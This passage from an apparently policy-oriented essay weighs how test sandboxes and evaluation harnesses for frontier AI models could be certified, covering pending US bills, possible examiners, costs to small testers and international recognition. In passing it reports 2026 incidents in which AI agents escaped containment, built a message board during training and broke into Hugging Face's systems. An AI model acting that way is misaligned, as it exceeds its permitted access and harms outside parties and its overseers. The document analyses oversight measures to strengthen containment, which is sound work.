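| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and liability for unintended actions against outsiders |
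| **MONITOR Act** | Independent verification organisations | A licence before release |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

Certified environments would matter more under the two bills that rely on independent organisations, because the regulator would depend on results from tests it had not run. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills provides for certifying the environment itself.

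### Who would write the requirements

The US already has most of what it would need to certify sandboxes and harnesses. NIST and the National Security Agency run the existing American certification schemes, and both helped write the October practices. Turning those practices into testable requirements would be a natural next step.

The Dual EC case is a reason to hesitate about the National Security Agency. There is also reason to hesitate about NIST, whose part of the work would probably fall to CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISSI's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. An administration that wanted an American model released quickly might pressure CAISSI to accept the developer's test environment.

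Developers know the most about how their models escape, so they would have to help write the standard. They would also have an interest in requirements that their existing systems already meet, much like the lock manufacturers whose standards left out bumping. One protection is to publish each draft and test it against the 2026 incidents. A draft is too weak if every environment that failed in 2026 would have passed it. The *Framework* proposes something similar for its hazard levels.

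### Who has the skill to examine an environment

| Possible examiner | What it would bring | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Common Criteria and FIPS 140 laboratories** | Accreditation and experience in attacking products | Probably little experience with AI agents, and vendors usually choose and pay them |
| **AI testing firms** | Experience of how models behave in a sandbox | They would be examining their competitors or their customers |
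| **Federally funded research centres** | Secure buildings, technical staff and no reliance on developers' money | They depend on the agencies that sponsor them |
| **Government AI institutes** | Early access to some unreleased models, and their own tools | They would be judging software that they build or use |

A security laboratory could examine the barrier and the gateway while an AI testing firm directs a model to attack them. Sharing the work would also make it harder for either to be lenient with a customer. But some of the AI testing firms had failures of their own in 2026 and would need to show that they had fixed them.

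The number of people required may be manageable. If 30 environments each need an examination twice a year, and each examination takes four people five weeks, the total is 1,200 weeks of work a year, or about 26 people working full time for 46 weeks. Hiring 26 people who know both computer security and AI agents would be hard but possible for governments that pay less than AI companies do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has recruited top technical staff on lower salaries.

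### Whether AISI could judge its own software

AISI offers an Engineering Playbook as well as Inspect. The Playbook is for anyone from a researcher running a first test to an organisation that needs a complete system, and AISI describes its five layers as a model that others can copy. AISI probably knows the software better than anyone else in government.

That knowledge would be valuable to an examiner, but AISI would have trouble serving as one. If it certified environments, the ones built on its own design would have an advantage over rival designs, even if its staff tried to be fair. A serious flaw in Inspect would also embarrass AISI, which would be responsible for reporting it.

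The aftermath of the July incident shows how one organization can take on several roles. AISI itself decided which repairs it needed and when it was ready to resume. It was unusually open about the process, and there is no sign that it resumed too early. But a private firm that investigated itself and declared itself ready would have attracted more criticism.

The National Cyber Security Centre could be the certifier, since it has certified products under Common Criteria. But it advised AISI on the repairs, so it would partly be checking its own advice. A foreign institute or an independent laboratory would be a better choice for AISI's own environment. AISI could still maintain the software, supply test cases and help write the requirements.

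CAISI has a similar conflict. It tests models, has adopted AISI's sandboxing tools, and is part of the agency that accredits laboratories. Moving the final decision to another agency would help if that agency has people who can understand the evidence.

### Who would pay, and what would happen to small evaluators

Charging the operator, the obvious arrangement, has the drawbacks of vendor-paid laboratories and burdens small organisations most. If a certificate costs $200,000, roughly what ABI Research estimates for FIPS 140-3, and must be renewed every six months at the same price, the operator pays $400,000 a year. That is $2,000 per evaluation for a developer that runs 200 a year, and $40,000 per evaluation for a small tester that runs ten.

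Some small testers would give up. Those that remained would probably be the ones with the closest commercial ties to developers, which would defeat part of the purpose of outside testing. A developer could also use the lack of a certificate as a pretext for turning away an evaluator whose findings it expected to dislike.

The other objection is delay. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only days with a new model, and that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If certification takes months, an evaluator cannot wait to start it until a developer offers access. If the rules forbade testing without a certificate, the model might reach the public with fewer outside tests.

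If 20 small testers shared one certified environment and split the $400,000, each would pay $20,000 a year, or $2,000 per evaluation, the same as the large developer. They would not need to build their own sandboxes and could start as soon as they received the model. Each would still have to pay for its own accreditation and for people to answer alarms.

Certification might also give small testers better access. Hurel and colleagues describe how developers restrict access because they worry about security, which leaves evaluators without the information they need to do good work. A certified environment would address some of those worries. Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that standards leave developers and evaluators with less to negotiate before each test.

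If a developer hosts the shared environment, the developer can watch the evaluators' work and withdraw their access. If a government hosts it, evaluators might hesitate to publish results that embarrass the government. A publicly funded non-profit would avoid some of these problems, though it could still become a bottleneck when several companies release models in the same month.

The objections are strong against a rule that covers every test, but much weaker if the rule is narrow. A university group that tests a publicly available model on harmless tasks does not need a certificate. For an urgent test of a dangerous model, the rules could allow an uncertified environment for a few days if it is completely offline, a named person is responsible, and the operator reports the test to an outside body. Public money could pay for examining the shared components, since everyone who relies on the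 results would benefit.

### Whether countries would accept one another's certificates

Governments already have a forum where they could discuss this. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU, including the US, UK, Japan and Kenya. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July. Getting governments to rely on a foreign laboratory's verdict is much harder than getting them to agree on guidance.

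As under Common Criteria, governments would probably limit recognition to the more standardised examinations. Of the four levels sketched earlier, that means level 2, which consists mainly of tests that another country could repeat. An extra obstacle to recognising level 3 is that it calls for attacks by the strongest available models, which the US government might not want a foreign laboratory to have before their release.

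China is not in the network, although, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes, most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies. A Western tester could use a certified environment to test a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, but the certificate would not help with tests the Chinese developer ran itself.

To discourage developers from seeking certification in the most lenient country, members could agree to share reports of escapes and let any member stop accepting a certificate after an escape. Getting every member to agree to withdraw a certificate could take longer than the six months it is valid.

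### A label, a purchasing condition or a legal duty

| | Who has to comply | How soon it could start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary label** | Nobody | Within months | Careless operators can ignore it |
| **Purchasing condition** | Anyone who wants the buyer's business | Perhaps within a year | It doesn't reach tests that developers run for themselves |
| **Legal duty** | Everyone the law covers | Probably two years or more | It is slow to change and could block urgent tests |

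A voluntary label would be the easiest to correct if the first requirements turned out badly, which seems likely. Under the White House accord, large companies have accepted outside checks without a law, at least on paper. But the companies most willing to apply for a label may be the ones that need it least. A label that is easy to get could also attract less trustworthy applicants, as the TRUSTe seal did. Australia has chosen a voluntary approach to AI generally. Its government proposed mandatory rules in 2024, including conformity assessments, and dropped them in December 2025.

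Government purchasing conditions made Common Criteria and FIPS 140 matter, but they would work less well on AI developers. According to the *Framework*, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work, which is a modest sum for the largest AI companies. Developers have much more power over the outside testers they hire. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all required a certificate, Irregular would have to get one or lose much of its business. But this requirement, like the conditions developers already set for outside testers, would not cover the developers' own tests. Governments could close part of this gap by accepting a developer's test results only if they came from a certified environment.

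A legal duty could cover developers' own tests as well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports government requirements for safety and security, and cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards. OpenAI's support is useful, but it could afford certification far more easily than its smaller competitors.

A legal duty to certify that covered only "evaluations" would be too narrow. OpenAI's agents built their message board during training, so the duty would not have applied when the problem began. Developers could also avoid it by calling a test something else. The October practices have a better scope because they also apply to training.

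Certification would also start late. Hashim and colleagues regard the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, though the emergency power to stop a dangerous model would start almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and laboratories then took as long to certify as the average FIPS 140 validation takes, the first certificates would arrive around June 2029.

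The bill's liability rule might do more for containment than a certificate would. If developers had to pay for the damage their models caused to others, they would have a reason to fix a weak sandbox before any examiner asked about it. The law would need to prevent a certificate from being a complete defence. Otherwise, developers could use one against their victims, as British banks did with certified payment terminals.

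Liability is much less useful for measurement. Hugging Face could show that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems, but someone harmed by a model that a faulty scorer had passed as safe might never learn that the scorer was to blame. The case for requiring outside examination is therefore stronger for the harness than for the sandbox, even though the sandbox is easier to certify.
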